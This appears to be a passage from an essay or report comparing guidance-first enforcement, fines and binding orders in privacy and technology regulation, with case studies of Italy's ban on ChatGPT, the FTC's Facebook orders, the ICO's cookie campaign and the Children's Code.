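The research design is stronger for workplace safety. California's safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, so *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs, wages or sales. Random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected firms were improving anyway. But the study compared inspection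 with no inspection, so it can't separate the effect of an inspector's advice from the effect of the penalties an inspector can impose.

Scholz later reviewed his own research on OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (1997). He reported that safety improved after an inspection that ended in a penalty, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. His explanation was that busy managers overlook risks, and even a tiny fine draws their attention to one. Offices that cooperated with firms and punished them less often but more severely also reduced injuries more efficiently than offices that applied the rules rigidly.

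These findings support small fines, but mainly for problems that the firm would rather not have. Accidents are expensive, and Levine told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. A technology company also wants to avoid security holes and leaks of customer data, so a warning may be enough to make it fix them. A warning is less likely to work against profitable tracking, because an advertising company already knows that it collects people's data and benefits from doing so.

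On his web page *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite also cites a 2016 review of corporate crime more broadly, by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, as support. It pooled earlier studies of corporate deterrence and found the most consistent effects where agencies combined several kinds of measure. This is good evidence for using a mixture of tools but weaker evidence for the order in which the pyramid uses them, because a regulator could combine inspections, advice and fines without holding the fines back.

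### Why technology regulators start with advice

The most practical reason to start with advice is that regulators lack staff. Writing in 2014, Zuiderveen Borgesius described Europe's data protection authorities as short of people and money, yet responsible for supervising the whole private sector and much of the public sector. Emailing a thousand firms costs less than one lawsuit. But if firms can see that the regulator lacks the staff to escalate to penalties, they have less reason to take the email seriously. The pollution study suggests that a poorly funded regulator should send the emails and also bring one or two cases that everyone in the industry will hear about.

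Unsettled rules are a better reason to start with advice. Data protection law relies on terms that are open to interpretation, and in 2014 lawyers still disagreed about whether it covered firms that tracked people without knowing their names. Authorities may hesitate to fine a company when a court will first have to decide whether the law applies at all. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, argued that regulators must lean on persuasion wherever technology changes faster than officials can rewrite the rules. Scholz added that any uniform rule will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. A flexible inspector can overlook a trivial breach in exchange for a change that does more good, as the Californian agency did.

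In a young industry, officials may not know what they should be preventing. As Scholz pointed out, a firm usually discovers how to make money from a new product long before anybody discovers the harm it does. An early fine may punish the wrong thing, and a regulator who has antagonized the industry will have trouble learning what to prevent. This argument justifies advice while the harm is unknown, but it gets weaker with every year that the product is on the market.

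South Korea's government is applying this reasoning to AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT calls its approach "minimum regulation", according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a briefing for American exporters. The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the ministry is generally postponing fines and investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as a death or a violation of human rights. The ministry has published guidelines on matters such as which systems count as high-impact, and a help desk at the software industry's association answers firms' questions.

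Deferring fines is easy to defend, because firms can't obey a rule that nobody has explained yet. It's harder to justify putting off investigations, because tit for tat works only if the regulator knows who complied. A ministry that doesn't investigate during the grace period won't know which firms used the time to comply.

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, praised the South Korean law in October 2026 as a reference for other countries, according to the news agency Newspim in 심 (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* ("AWS: South Korea's AI Basic Act is a reference case for global regulation"). The report highlighted the law's emphasis on guidance over punishment in its first year. Amazon sells AI services, so it has a commercial interest in lenient enforcement. We would expect it to approve of the law whether the law were sensible or toothless, so its praise is hardly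 evidence of either.

### The compliance trap

Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, identified a weakness in the pyramid that is unrelated to the size of the fines. In a 2006 article on competition enforcement in Australia, she called it a "compliance trap". If business leaders and politicians don't think the forbidden conduct is seriously wrong, they see severe penalties as unfair. The firms complain, and the government may rein in the regulator. If the regulator avoids this by treating breaches as technicalities, it never persuades anyone that the law matters. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* raises the related problem of how the public reacts to escalation when it doesn't share the morality behind a law or accept its makers' authority.

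Technology regulators can be criticized for being too harsh or too lenient. Many people click "accept" without much thought and like the free services they get in return, so a heavy fine over cookies may seem fussy to them. By 2014, critics were saying that Spain's data protection authority was too aggressive and that Ireland's was not enforcing the law against Facebook.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator's patience makes later punishment legitimate. If a regulator has explained the rule, warned the firm and given it time, the firm will find it harder to claim that the fine was unfair, and other firms will be more likely to side with the regulator. I find this convincing when the dispute is about procedure, as it is in many complaints about heavy-handed regulators.

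Advice doesn't help when the firm rejects the rule itself. A company that thinks targeted advertising is harmless will still think so after several letters of advice. Moving to penalties then takes political backing, which a regulator can't create by following the steps in the right order.

### A pyramid without a top

A regulator with no serious penalty can escalate only so far, and a firm that knows this can treat every step as advice. The people who developed the theory accept this. Braithwaite wrote that removing the top of the enforcement pyramid makes persuasion at the bottom less likely to work, and Scholz thought that the biggest credible threat determines how much a regulator can get from every firm, including the cooperative ones. By that standard South Korea's regime is not really responsive regulation, since its fines are tiny and, for now, mostly on hold.

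Large technology firms have refused weakly backed requests from regulators before. In 2012 Europe's data protection authorities asked Google to postpone a new privacy policy, which let it combine data across its services, until they had examined it. Google refused. Spain later fined it 900,000 euros, and France imposed the fine that Reding called pocket money.

One reply from supporters of advice is that the threat need not be a fine. Braithwaite and a colleague interviewed executives at large corporations that had been through public scandals. The executives cared deeply about the bad publicity, though few reported serious damage to profits. A regulator that can impose only tiny fines can still publicly name a company, which may be enough to change its behavior if its customers can go elsewhere.

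Regulators can also bluff. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a study of British water pollution inspectors who were backed only by tiny fines. Rather than rely on these, the inspectors talked about the humiliation of appearing in court and gave the impression that things would inevitably end badly. This worked on many polluters, but Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a single litigious firm could destroy the illusion. Bluffing is less likely to work on a company with hundreds of lawyers, who will look up the maximum fine.

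The most promising reply is that the threat at the top of the pyramid can be a new law. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a second pyramid for whole industries, in which the government begins with self-regulation and moves towards detailed rules and automatic punishment if the industry abuses its freedom. A firm might then follow weak guidance because it fears a stronger statute, and trade associations might press their members to comply for the same reason. But the threat depends on the legislature's willingness to act, and the firms it targets are among those best able to lobby against a new law.

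## The case for binding orders over fines

A regulator that can impose only trivial fines may still have the power to make a firm stop. Supporters of binding orders think this power matters more than fines or advice. A fine, however large, is a payment for past conduct and leaves the firm to decide what to do next. On this view, a firm changes its product when a regulator tells it exactly what to do, someone checks, and it can't sell in the market until it has obeyed.

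### How an order changes the calculation

The platform in the earlier example earns 400 million euros a year from an unlawful practice, so each month of delay before a fine earns it another 33 million. Suppose its total profit in the country is 1 billion a year, and the regulator bars it from operating there until it drops the practice. Keeping the practice would then cost it 83 million a month, while dropping it would cost 33 million, so delay would hurt the firm even without a fine.

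A firm facing a ban generally does better to comply whenever its yearly profit from the market exceeds the yearly cost of obeying. Neither the chance of a fine nor its size affects this comparison, so a ban could work even where fines are tiny.

But a ban works only if it binds while the firm appeals and the regulator can tell whether the firm has obeyed. If the unlawful practice is the whole business, C is as large as M, and a ban will drive the firm out instead of reforming it. A firm may also leave a small country if a special version of the product would cost more than the country is worth to it.

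### The instruments

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority restrict or ban the processing of personal data, order a firm to bring its processing into compliance in a specified way by a deadline, and order it to erase data. A firm that disobeys can be fined up to 4% of turnover for that alone.

A deletion order takes away what the firm gained by breaking the law. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A fine would have left Everalbum with the models.

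Some orders appoint an outside monitor who inspects the firm for years and reports on whether it is obeying. This should make violations easier to detect, and detection is the weak point in most deterrence. But the firm usually pays the monitor, and Chopra warned that such monitors often lack independence.

If a regulator can't or won't block a service, it can attach a periodic penalty to the order, as the Dutch authority did with Apple and the Norwegian authority did with Meta. Unlike a ban, this works only if the penalty exceeds the cost of obeying over the same period.

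### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in OpenAI's ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The bug had prompted the investigation, but the Garante's main complaints were that OpenAI had no proper legal ground for training its models on personal data, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

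OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures. The Garante would suspend the ban if OpenAI carried out seven of them by 30 April. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had done so, and service resumed that day. The table groups the seven measures by subject, following Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

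| What the Garante ordered | What OpenAI did | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data for training | Published the explanation in its privacy policy and help pages | Formal |
| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training | Relied on "legitimate interest", a ground that does not require consent | Formal |
| Show people the notice before they register | Put links on the home, login and registration pages | Product, but slight |
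| Let users and non-users object to training on their data | Offered online forms | Product |
| Let people correct false output about them or, if that was impossible, have their data erased | Took requests by form and email, and went on researching correction | Product, in part |
| Keep out minors on the basis of their declared age | Asked for a date of birth, blocked under-13s and had teenagers confirm a parent's consent | Product |

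OpenAI made these changes quickly and applied several of them across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The changes also required little of OpenAI, which did not have to delete a model or stop training on data from the web. It told the Garante that users had been able to object to training on their chats since the launch, and through an online form since February 2023, so the order partly extended an existing option. ThePrint reported that the new objection form asked for detailed personal information and evidence from relevant prompts. A child could pass the age gate by entering a false birthday.

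The other two measures were due after ChatGPT came back. One was a plan for real age verification. OpenAI sent a list of options on the deadline, 31 May, and in September told the Garante that it had chosen an outside company, Yoti, to check identity documents or estimate age from a selfie. The other was an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante in advance. By the campaign's deadline, OpenAI had placed notices in two newspapers, given an interview to one of them and put up a web page, all without the Garante's agreement. It then offered radio and television messages, which the Garante judged inadequate.

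OpenAI was two days early in meeting the demands it had to satisfy to return to the Italian market, but it fell short on the campaign, which was not a condition of its return. This fits the theory, but the campaign was also harder to carry out than a web form, and OpenAI argued that it had little time and limited resources and experience for it.

The Garante did not restore the ban when OpenAI disobeyed its order to run a campaign. In November 2024, nineteen months after blocking ChatGPT, it fined OpenAI 15 million euros, about 1.6% of the company's 2023 turnover. Of this, 5.68 million was for disobeying the campaign order, 9 million was for the original failings, and 320,000 was for not reporting the data breach to the Garante. The Garante said the original failings had ended only because of its emergency intervention. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

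OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the new campaign order. In March 2025 Rome's civil court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that the Garante should have handed over the file in February 2024, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and so became the lead authority for the company's cross-border cases (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

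The fine that followed the ban therefore brought in nothing. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), it was also the only fine of its kind on generative AI in Europe. The April 2023 changes rested on a separate order, which OpenAI did not challenge in this appeal. But the Garante also ordered a new campaign, and that order fared no better than the fine. The ban was effective because it came into force at once, before any court had heard the case.

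### Facebook and the FTC

The American case is less encouraging. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users by, among other things, making their friend lists public without their approval and letting outside apps collect nearly all of a user's data after promising to limit the apps to what they needed.

The FTC finalized its settlement order with Facebook in August 2012. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before overriding their settings. Facebook also had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and submit to an independent audit every two years for 20 years (Digital Commerce 360, 2012). The order carried no fine, but each later violation could cost up to 16,000 dollars a day, according to the Washington Examiner's *FTC finalizes privacy settlement with Facebook*. The threat was credible because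 the FTC had announced a 22.5 million dollar penalty against Google the day before for breaking a similar promise. One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, voted against the Facebook order, objecting that Facebook had denied liability and that the order might not cover everything said on the platform (FTC, 2012). He was particularly worried about apps written by outsiders.

The order failed most visibly with outside apps. In 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to the data of their users' friends, but it let existing developers keep that access for at least another year, and some favoured ones until 2018. One of these developers harvested data on millions of people for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Chopra cited internal documents about letting apps that spent enough on advertising collect excessive data, and cutting off those that spent less. Facebook also asked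 people for phone numbers for security purposes and used them for advertising. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy programme during these years, but the FTC opened its investigation only in March 2018, after journalists exposed Cambridge Analytica.

Facebook's $5 billion settlement followed in July 2019 and was more than 15 times the FTC's previous record for a privacy violation (Polonetsky 2019, *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky*). The 2012 order had not prevented the conduct, but it made this penalty possible, because the FTC generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first act of deception. Facebook also had to create a privacy committee on its board, accept a new independent assessor and have Zuckerberg personally certify compliance, according to the Open Markets Institute's *After the FTC Fails to Fix Facebook*.

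Christine Wilson, one of the three commissioners in the majority, said that the new order "installs privacy guardrails at every level of the company". Rebecca Slaughter, who dissented, argued that the settlement changed nothing fundamental about Facebook's practices, and would have sued both the company and Zuckerberg, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*. Chopra, the other dissenter, wanted a stronger order as well as a larger fine. He objected to letting Facebook decide for itself how much data to collect, and pointed out that the FTC could have reopened the 2012 order and limited the collection, sharing and use of data directly, without first going to a federal court.

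The new order took effect in 2020. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with it and had misled parents about who could contact their children through its Messenger Kids app. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme complied. Meta rejected the allegations and went to court to stop the agency from reopening the order. The FTC's proposal was much closer to the Italian model than either earlier order because it tied market access to an outsider's approval.

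### Why the results differed

ChatGPT stayed off in Italy until OpenAI acted, so delay hurt OpenAI. Facebook, by contrast, kept operating and earning while the FTC had to discover and prove a violation. The Garante could also check compliance itself by looking for the link on ChatGPT's registration page, whereas the FTC relied on an assessor that Facebook had hired. A privacy programme can be well documented even while the advertising team makes exceptions to it.

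Vague wording only partly explains Facebook's failure to comply. The order's requirement for a "comprehensive privacy program" was vague, but its ban on misleading users was clear, and Chopra noted that Facebook went back to the conduct that had led to the first case.

The Italian ban may have worked because the Garante asked for little. Asking users for their date of birth costs OpenAI almost nothing, whereas cutting off outside developers threatened the advertising revenue they brought to Facebook. OpenAI also had reason to fear that other European authorities, which set up a joint task force in April 2023, would copy the ban. The timing of the assessment matters too, since Facebook would also have looked cooperative four weeks after the 2012 order. The Italian case shows that a ban can produce inexpensive, visible changes within weeks. It doesn't show that a ban, which no regulator tried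 on Facebook, would have made the company give up a profitable practice for six years.

### Objections

Officials may design products badly. The Garante, for example, specified an age gate that any child could evade. A regulator can avoid this by ordering a result and letting the firm choose the method, as the Garante did with OpenAI's age verification system. But an order that leaves too much to the firm starts to resemble Facebook's privacy programme. The safest orders name a result that an outsider can test, such as "an account registered as a child's receives no targeted advertising".

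Bans also hurt users. About 1.8 million people in Italy used ChatGPT in March 2023, and they lost access for four weeks, although the bug had potentially exposed the data of only 440 Italians. The lawyer Carlo Blengino, in a mailing-list post quoted by Benedetto (2023), objected that the Garante's president had signed the order alone and that it gave no reasons for the urgency. The full board ratified it nine days later. Defenders can reply that the ban was short because its conditions were clear, and that the complaint about training potentially concerned everyone in Italy with information online. A warning with a two-week deadline might have produced the same changes without the interruption, but the Garante didn't try one.

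The most serious objection is that few regulators will block a service that millions of people use. Italy blocked ChatGPT when it was four months old. Even the Garante later chose a fine when OpenAI fell short on the campaign, and in July 2026 it fined the chatbot company Character.AI 158,000 euros, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Regulators can make the threat more believable by restricting only part of a service. They can stop one use of data, or freeze new launches as the FTC proposed for Meta, and leave existing users with what they have. They can also act before people depend on the product.

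Acting early has become harder in Europe. Once a firm has a recognised base in one EU country, authorities in the others can generally take only urgent, provisional measures against its cross-border data processing. In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm calls the choice of country "a strategic lever for risk management" and expects the OpenAI file to go to Ireland. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes supervising AI firms through engagement and recommendations.

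The Irish regulator also issues orders. In September 2026 it fined Google 403 million euros over location data and gave it six months to bring its processing into compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland's data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). But courts can undo orders as well as fines. In June, The Irish Times reported that the regulator was having to reconsider its ban on TikTok's data transfers after a court ruling (*Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, 2026).

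## What firms did when they were warned or given time

Supporters of guidance-first regulation expect most firms to change when a regulator warns them or gives them time to adapt. Deterrence theorists expect those firms to make only the changes that cost them little. Enforcement in Britain, California and the EU comes close to a test of both predictions, because regulators there warned many firms and at first fined few.

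### The ICO's letters about cookies

Late in 2023 the ICO checked the UK's 100 most visited websites and wrote to 53 of them about their advertising cookies. The trade magazine Digiday reported that sites had 30 days to add a "reject all" button as prominent as their "accept all" button, or face a fine. During 2024, 52 of the 53 changed how they used advertising cookies, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The exception, a gossip forum called Tattle Life, did not engage with the ICO, which put it under investigation.

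The same year, the ICO reprimanded the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming, whose site had been sharing visitors' data with advertising firms before visitors could refuse. The investigation took nearly two years. The company's changes took effect the day after the ICO notified it of the breach, and it paid no fine.

In January 2025 the ICO (2025) extended the campaign to the top 1,000 sites, having assessed the top 200 and sent its concerns to 134 of them. If the 134 include the original 53, then 81 of the second hundred were still failing about a year after the ICO began warning the first hundred. Those sites apparently changed only when they got their own letters. In the American pollution study, by contrast, fining one plant changed the behaviour of other plants in the state almost as much as that of the fined plant. Warnings may influence other firms less than fines do.

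By July 2025 the ICO had written to all 1,000 sites, according to its *Online tracking strategy update* (2025). To pass its checks, a site must not store non-essential advertising cookies before the visitor has chosen or without consent, and must make refusing as easy as accepting. In the December 2025 results, described in the first section, 564 sites had failed and then improved. The ICO sent a preliminary enforcement notice, a formal warning that an order may follow, in only 17 cases, so about 97% of those sites improved after at most a letter or the opening of an investigation. By April 2026, 992 sites had passed their latest test, up from 979 in December, according to the *Online tracking strategy update* (2026). Slaughter and May noted that this update mentioned no fines, although a 2025 law had increased the ICO's power to impose them for cookie breaches.

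This is the best evidence that warnings can work at scale, but the ICO credits the result to "this threat of enforcement action." A site owner who ignored the first letter could expect a second, then an investigation, and the 17 notices showed that the ICO would go further. In terms of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, nearly every site owner complied at the bottom steps because they could see that tougher ones would follow.

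The ICO also went to the companies that sell cookie banners. In December 2025 it reported that these vendors supplied nearly 80% of the top 500 sites. By January 2026 two of the largest, OneTrust and Usercentrics, had written UK-specific templates that follow the ICO's guidance, and two others had improved their existing templates.

This may outlast the letters, because a site that uses a compliant template has to make an effort to break the rules. Dimova and colleagues found that vendors barely reacted to enforcement between 2018 and 2024, when regulators brought their cases against website owners. In 2024, 55% of the banners from one vendor, Cookiebot, had a reject button, compared with 13% of those made with a free tool called Cookies Consent and 27% of those that sites had built themselves.

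### Checks by outsiders

The ICO measured its own campaign, and nobody else can repeat the measurement on the same sites because the ICO refused a request for the dataset of the top 1,000 websites in March 2026 (ICO, *IC-479478-B9S0*, 2026). It has promised a review of the campaign's impact later in 2026.

Two outside tests found far more breaches. The Birmingham web agency ALT Agency tested 200 well-known sites in February 2026 and found that 120 set analytics or marketing cookies before the visitor touched the banner, according to Greater Birmingham Chambers' *Majority of UK websites failing cookie compliance checks* (2026). Decision Marketing reported that every telecoms firm in the test failed, as did 90% of news and publishing sites.

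But the agency and the ICO were measuring different things. The ICO checked only advertising cookies, and the 2025 law lets sites use some cookies for statistics without asking first. A site could therefore pass the ICO's test and fail the agency's, and both results could be correct.

PrivacyScan's *The UK Cookie Compliance Index* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the ICO's figures. It covers 62 UK sites, scanned in August 2026, and reports that 31 let visitors accept with one click but offered no equivalent way to refuse. On 16 sites, trackers kept running after the scanner clicked "reject". A different definition of cookies can't explain the gap, because the ICO also checks whether refusing is as easy as accepting. The index is a weak source, though, because its unnamed author picked the sites by hand and uses the results to promote a scanning tool, and 22 of the sites had changed when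 the scanner returned a day later.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) examined 680 of the UK's top 10,000 sites, all of which used a vendor's consent banner. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting. Even PrivacyScan's figures, from a different sample, would put that share at about half today. British banners have probably improved a great deal, but 99% is likely too high an estimate of the share of sites that comply on an ordinary day.

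### Advice and fines in the rest of Europe

In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group that can't issue fines, wrote to the owners of 500 websites about problems with their OneTrust banners before filing formal complaints with regulators. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems, Dimova and colleagues report. The ICO got nearly all of its failing sites to make changes, but it had more power and took longer.

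Dimova and colleagues also compared countries. They measured compliance by the share of banners with a reject option, and counted each country's cookie cases and fines in a public database of privacy decisions.

| Country | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Total fines | Guidance published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.6% | 15 | none recorded | 2020 |
| Austria | 44.4% | 19 | none recorded | 2023 |
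| Spain | 43.2% | 74 | 37 million euros | 2019, 2020, 2023 |
| Slovakia | 42.7% | none recorded | none recorded | none recorded |
| France | 42.0% | 43 | 645 million euros | 2020 |
| Poland | 20.3% | 2 | 40,000 euros | none recorded |
| Lithuania | 14.1% | none recorded | none recorded | none recorded |

Denmark has the highest compliance and no recorded fines. France, which has by far the largest fines, is level with Slovakia, which has no recorded cases. Across 23 countries, compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of cases (0.42).

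The comparison can't show that advice works better than punishment. A country whose officials publish guidance may also have a public that cares about privacy. Websites also respond to regulators in other countries. After the French authority ruled against Google's banner, Google changed it throughout the EU. Slovakia's sites may likewise have improved because of regulators elsewhere.

Changes within a single country are better evidence, and those in France suggest that fines work better than guidance. The CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020 and gave firms until March 2021 to follow it. Dimova and colleagues found no jump in reject buttons after either date. In December 2021, the CNIL fined Google and Meta for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. By March 2022 the number of complying French sites had risen by 16%, and it rose by almost 22% more by September.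 One of the researchers works at the CNIL, and the noyb complaints may account for part of the rise, but sites that had ignored the recommendation began to follow it within three months of the fines.

Supporters of guidance can reply that the fines enforced a published rule, so other sites knew exactly what to copy because the CNIL had already told them. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) supports this, concluding that most sites comply quickly once a ruling condemns a specific design. In its sample, 60.6% of EU sites had accept and reject buttons on the first page, but so did 68.5% of non-EU sites. Some of the improvement may therefore be a change of fashion in banner design that has little to do with any one regulator.

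### The Children's Code

Most owners of the ICO's 1,000 sites are small compared with Google or Meta, so the ICO's Children's Code is a more direct test of how the largest firms respond to a transition period. The Code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. Privacy settings must be high by default, and location tracking and profiling must start switched off, unless the firm has a compelling reason to do otherwise. The Code explains how UK data protection law applies to children. Courts must take it into account, but the ICO's power to fine comes from data protection law itself.

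The government laid the Code before Parliament in 2020, and firms had until September 2021 to adapt. Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the ICO, later found 128 child safety and privacy changes that four companies had announced between 2017 and early 2024 (*Impact of regulation on children’s digital lives*, 2024).

| Company | Changes announced, 2017–24 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 61 | In 2021 Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default and stopped adults over 19 from messaging teenagers who did not follow them |
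| TikTok | 31 | In 2021 it made accounts private by default for ages 13 to 15 and turned off direct messages by default for new users aged 16 and 17 |
| Google | 25 | In 2021 YouTube turned off autoplay by default and made uploads by 13- to 17-year-olds private by default; Google turned off location history for under-18s with no way to turn it on |
| Snap | 11 | Its changes peaked in 2023, when it began to require more mutual friends before recommending a teenager's account |

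The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. The companies announced 42 of the 128 changes in 2021, more than in any other year. Wood classed 63 of the 128 as "by default", meaning that they protect a child without the child having to do anything. Only 12 of those came before 2021, but 25 came during that year, including 21 in the summer and early autumn, as the deadline approached.

The companies rarely gave the law as a reason for the changes. Only five of the announcements cited any legislation, and all five cited EU law. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap presented the changes as their own initiatives. Wood points out that a firm that praises a regulation may invite more of it. Executives were more open about the Code with legislators. In September 2020 TikTok's Theo Bertram told a committee of British MPs that the Code was "already changing our business operations". Snap's Jennifer Stout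 told American senators in 2021 that her company had complied with it. Executives have reasons to tell legislators what they want to hear, but these statements fit the dates of the changes.

Wood is not a neutral judge, because he oversaw the Code's development at the ICO. The children's charity 5Rights funded the research centre that published his report, and its chair, Beeban Kidron, had introduced the measure in the House of Lords. His count gives a new help page the same weight as a ban on messages from strangers. It also depends on what companies choose to publicise, and only eight of the 50 companies Wood asked about their changes replied. There is no comparison group, and building one would be hard because TikTok and Snap both said they were applying parts of the Code outside the UK or considering it.

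Despite these doubts, the Code is the most likely cause of the 2021 cluster of changes, because they closely match its standards and came near its deadline. It is less clear how much they protected children. A child who gives an adult's date of birth gets none of the defaults, and Wood had no data on how many children did this.

### California's cure period

When California began enforcing its Consumer Privacy Act in July 2020, the attorney general had to notify a business of an alleged violation and give it 30 days to comply before suing. A year later the attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that 75% of the businesses that had received notices had complied within the 30 days. The rest were still within that period or under investigation, so the final rate may have been higher.

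The figure resembles the ICO's and has the same weakness, since the enforcer was reporting on its own work. Many of the examples Bonta's office published concerned missing statements in privacy policies or a missing link for opting out of the sale of personal data. Fixing these requires formal changes or slight product changes that a web developer can make in an afternoon.

A high cure rate also doesn't measure compliance among firms that never got a notice. If a firm can avoid a penalty for its first breach by fixing it after a notice, it can wait for the notice before complying. Its expected penalty until then is zero, however large the maximum fine. The ICO's warnings had a similar effect in practice, but the ICO could have skipped them for a serious offender, while California's attorney general had to give notice first.

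In November 2020, voters had already approved Proposition 24, which ended the guarantee from January 2023 and let the authorities decide whether a business gets time to cure. In August 2022, while the guarantee still applied, the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay 1.2 million dollars after Bonta alleged that it had sold customers' data without telling them and had not fixed the problem within its 30 days. Comparing compliance before and after 2023 could not isolate the effect of the cure period, because Proposition 24 also created new duties and a new privacy agency.

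### Two years to prepare for the GDPR

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began applying it in May 2018, which in theory gave firms two years to change how they handled data. Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, looked for those changes in the monthly records of a global cloud computing provider. They compared about 16,000 EU firms with about 16,000 American firms of similar size in the same industries.

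Until May 2018 the two groups followed similar trends, with little sign that the EU firms were acting early. In a survey cited in the study, only 10% of firms expected to comply before the deadline, which helps explain this. Firms may have been preparing on paper, which storage records wouldn't show, but the two-year transition had almost no effect on the data they stored until it ended.

After the deadline, EU firms stored about 13% less data than the American firms in the first year and 26% less in the second. (The researchers measured the gap in logarithms, and an exact conversion of the second figure gives about 23%.) Stored data may have grown in both places, but more slowly in Europe. The result held when the researchers left out firms with more than one cloud provider. It also held when they left out firms that used the provider's web services, so cookie banners alone don't explain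 it.

Few of these firms can have been reacting to a fine of their own. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR made data about 20% more expensive to hold, because firms must secure personal data, keep records about it and answer people's requests to see or erase it. A firm can save that money by storing less, whether or not a regulator is watching. Firms gave up little by doing so, since the researchers estimate that total production costs rose by between 0.1% and 0.5%. The decline was larger in countries with stricter regulators, but the difference was not statistically significant.

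This evidence leaves out the largest technology companies because the researchers excluded firms that used data centres in both Europe and the United States. Among the firms they studied, larger ones faced smaller increases in the cost of data.

By contrast, websites' use of outside technology vendors, including trackers, fell sharply but soon rebounded, as the first section described. Garrett Johnson, a co-author of *Privacy and Market Concentration*, told the trade magazine AdExchanger that regulators had signalled that "the party is over", and the magazine described publishers as spooked.

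Cloud storage costs firms money every month, and the GDPR permanently raised that cost. Trackers, by contrast, bring in advertising income, which a website gives up only for as long as it fears a penalty. The fall and rebound in trackers look like firms holding back while they didn't know how severe the regulators would be, then returning to normal when little happened. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested the same information effect for the parents in Haifa. Another possible explanation is that websites, which also installed consent software in those months, put trackers back once they could ask permission for them.

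The biggest vendors may even have gained. While websites cut back, the market for these vendors' services became more concentrated.

### Where the changes stopped

In the cookie campaign and the Children's Code, firms changed most when the regulator had described a specific, visible change and set a deadline for it. The French grace period had both features and still failed, so firms also need some reason to expect a check. The cost of complying mattered too. ALT Agency's managing director says that fixing a banner takes most websites a few hours, but news publishers face a larger cost than the work itself. Three British publishers that had tested a "reject all" button told Digiday that adding one could have significant financial consequences.

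Some sites found ways to add a reject button and protect their income. After the ICO's first letters, a few moved to advertising that does not track readers, which is a costly change. Others adopted "consent or pay", where visitors either accept tracking or buy a subscription. The 2025 banner study found these paywalls on 6.3% of EU sites, compared with 0.7% in the first study of them. The ICO has since published guidance on when it considers the model lawful.

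Many sites also updated their banners to follow the rules and then introduced new manipulative designs, according to *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026). The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, yet 57% of EU sites in the study made withdrawal difficult, which a regulator checking only the first page of a banner would miss.

The Children's Code had little effect on the companies' most valuable decision, how hard to look for children who lie about their age. Wood cites an estimate that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. His list of 128 changes includes only four on checking age, from YouTube and Meta. The four companies accepted the Code, which came as guidance with a year's notice, but they belong to NetChoice, a trade group that sued to block a binding California law modelled on it.

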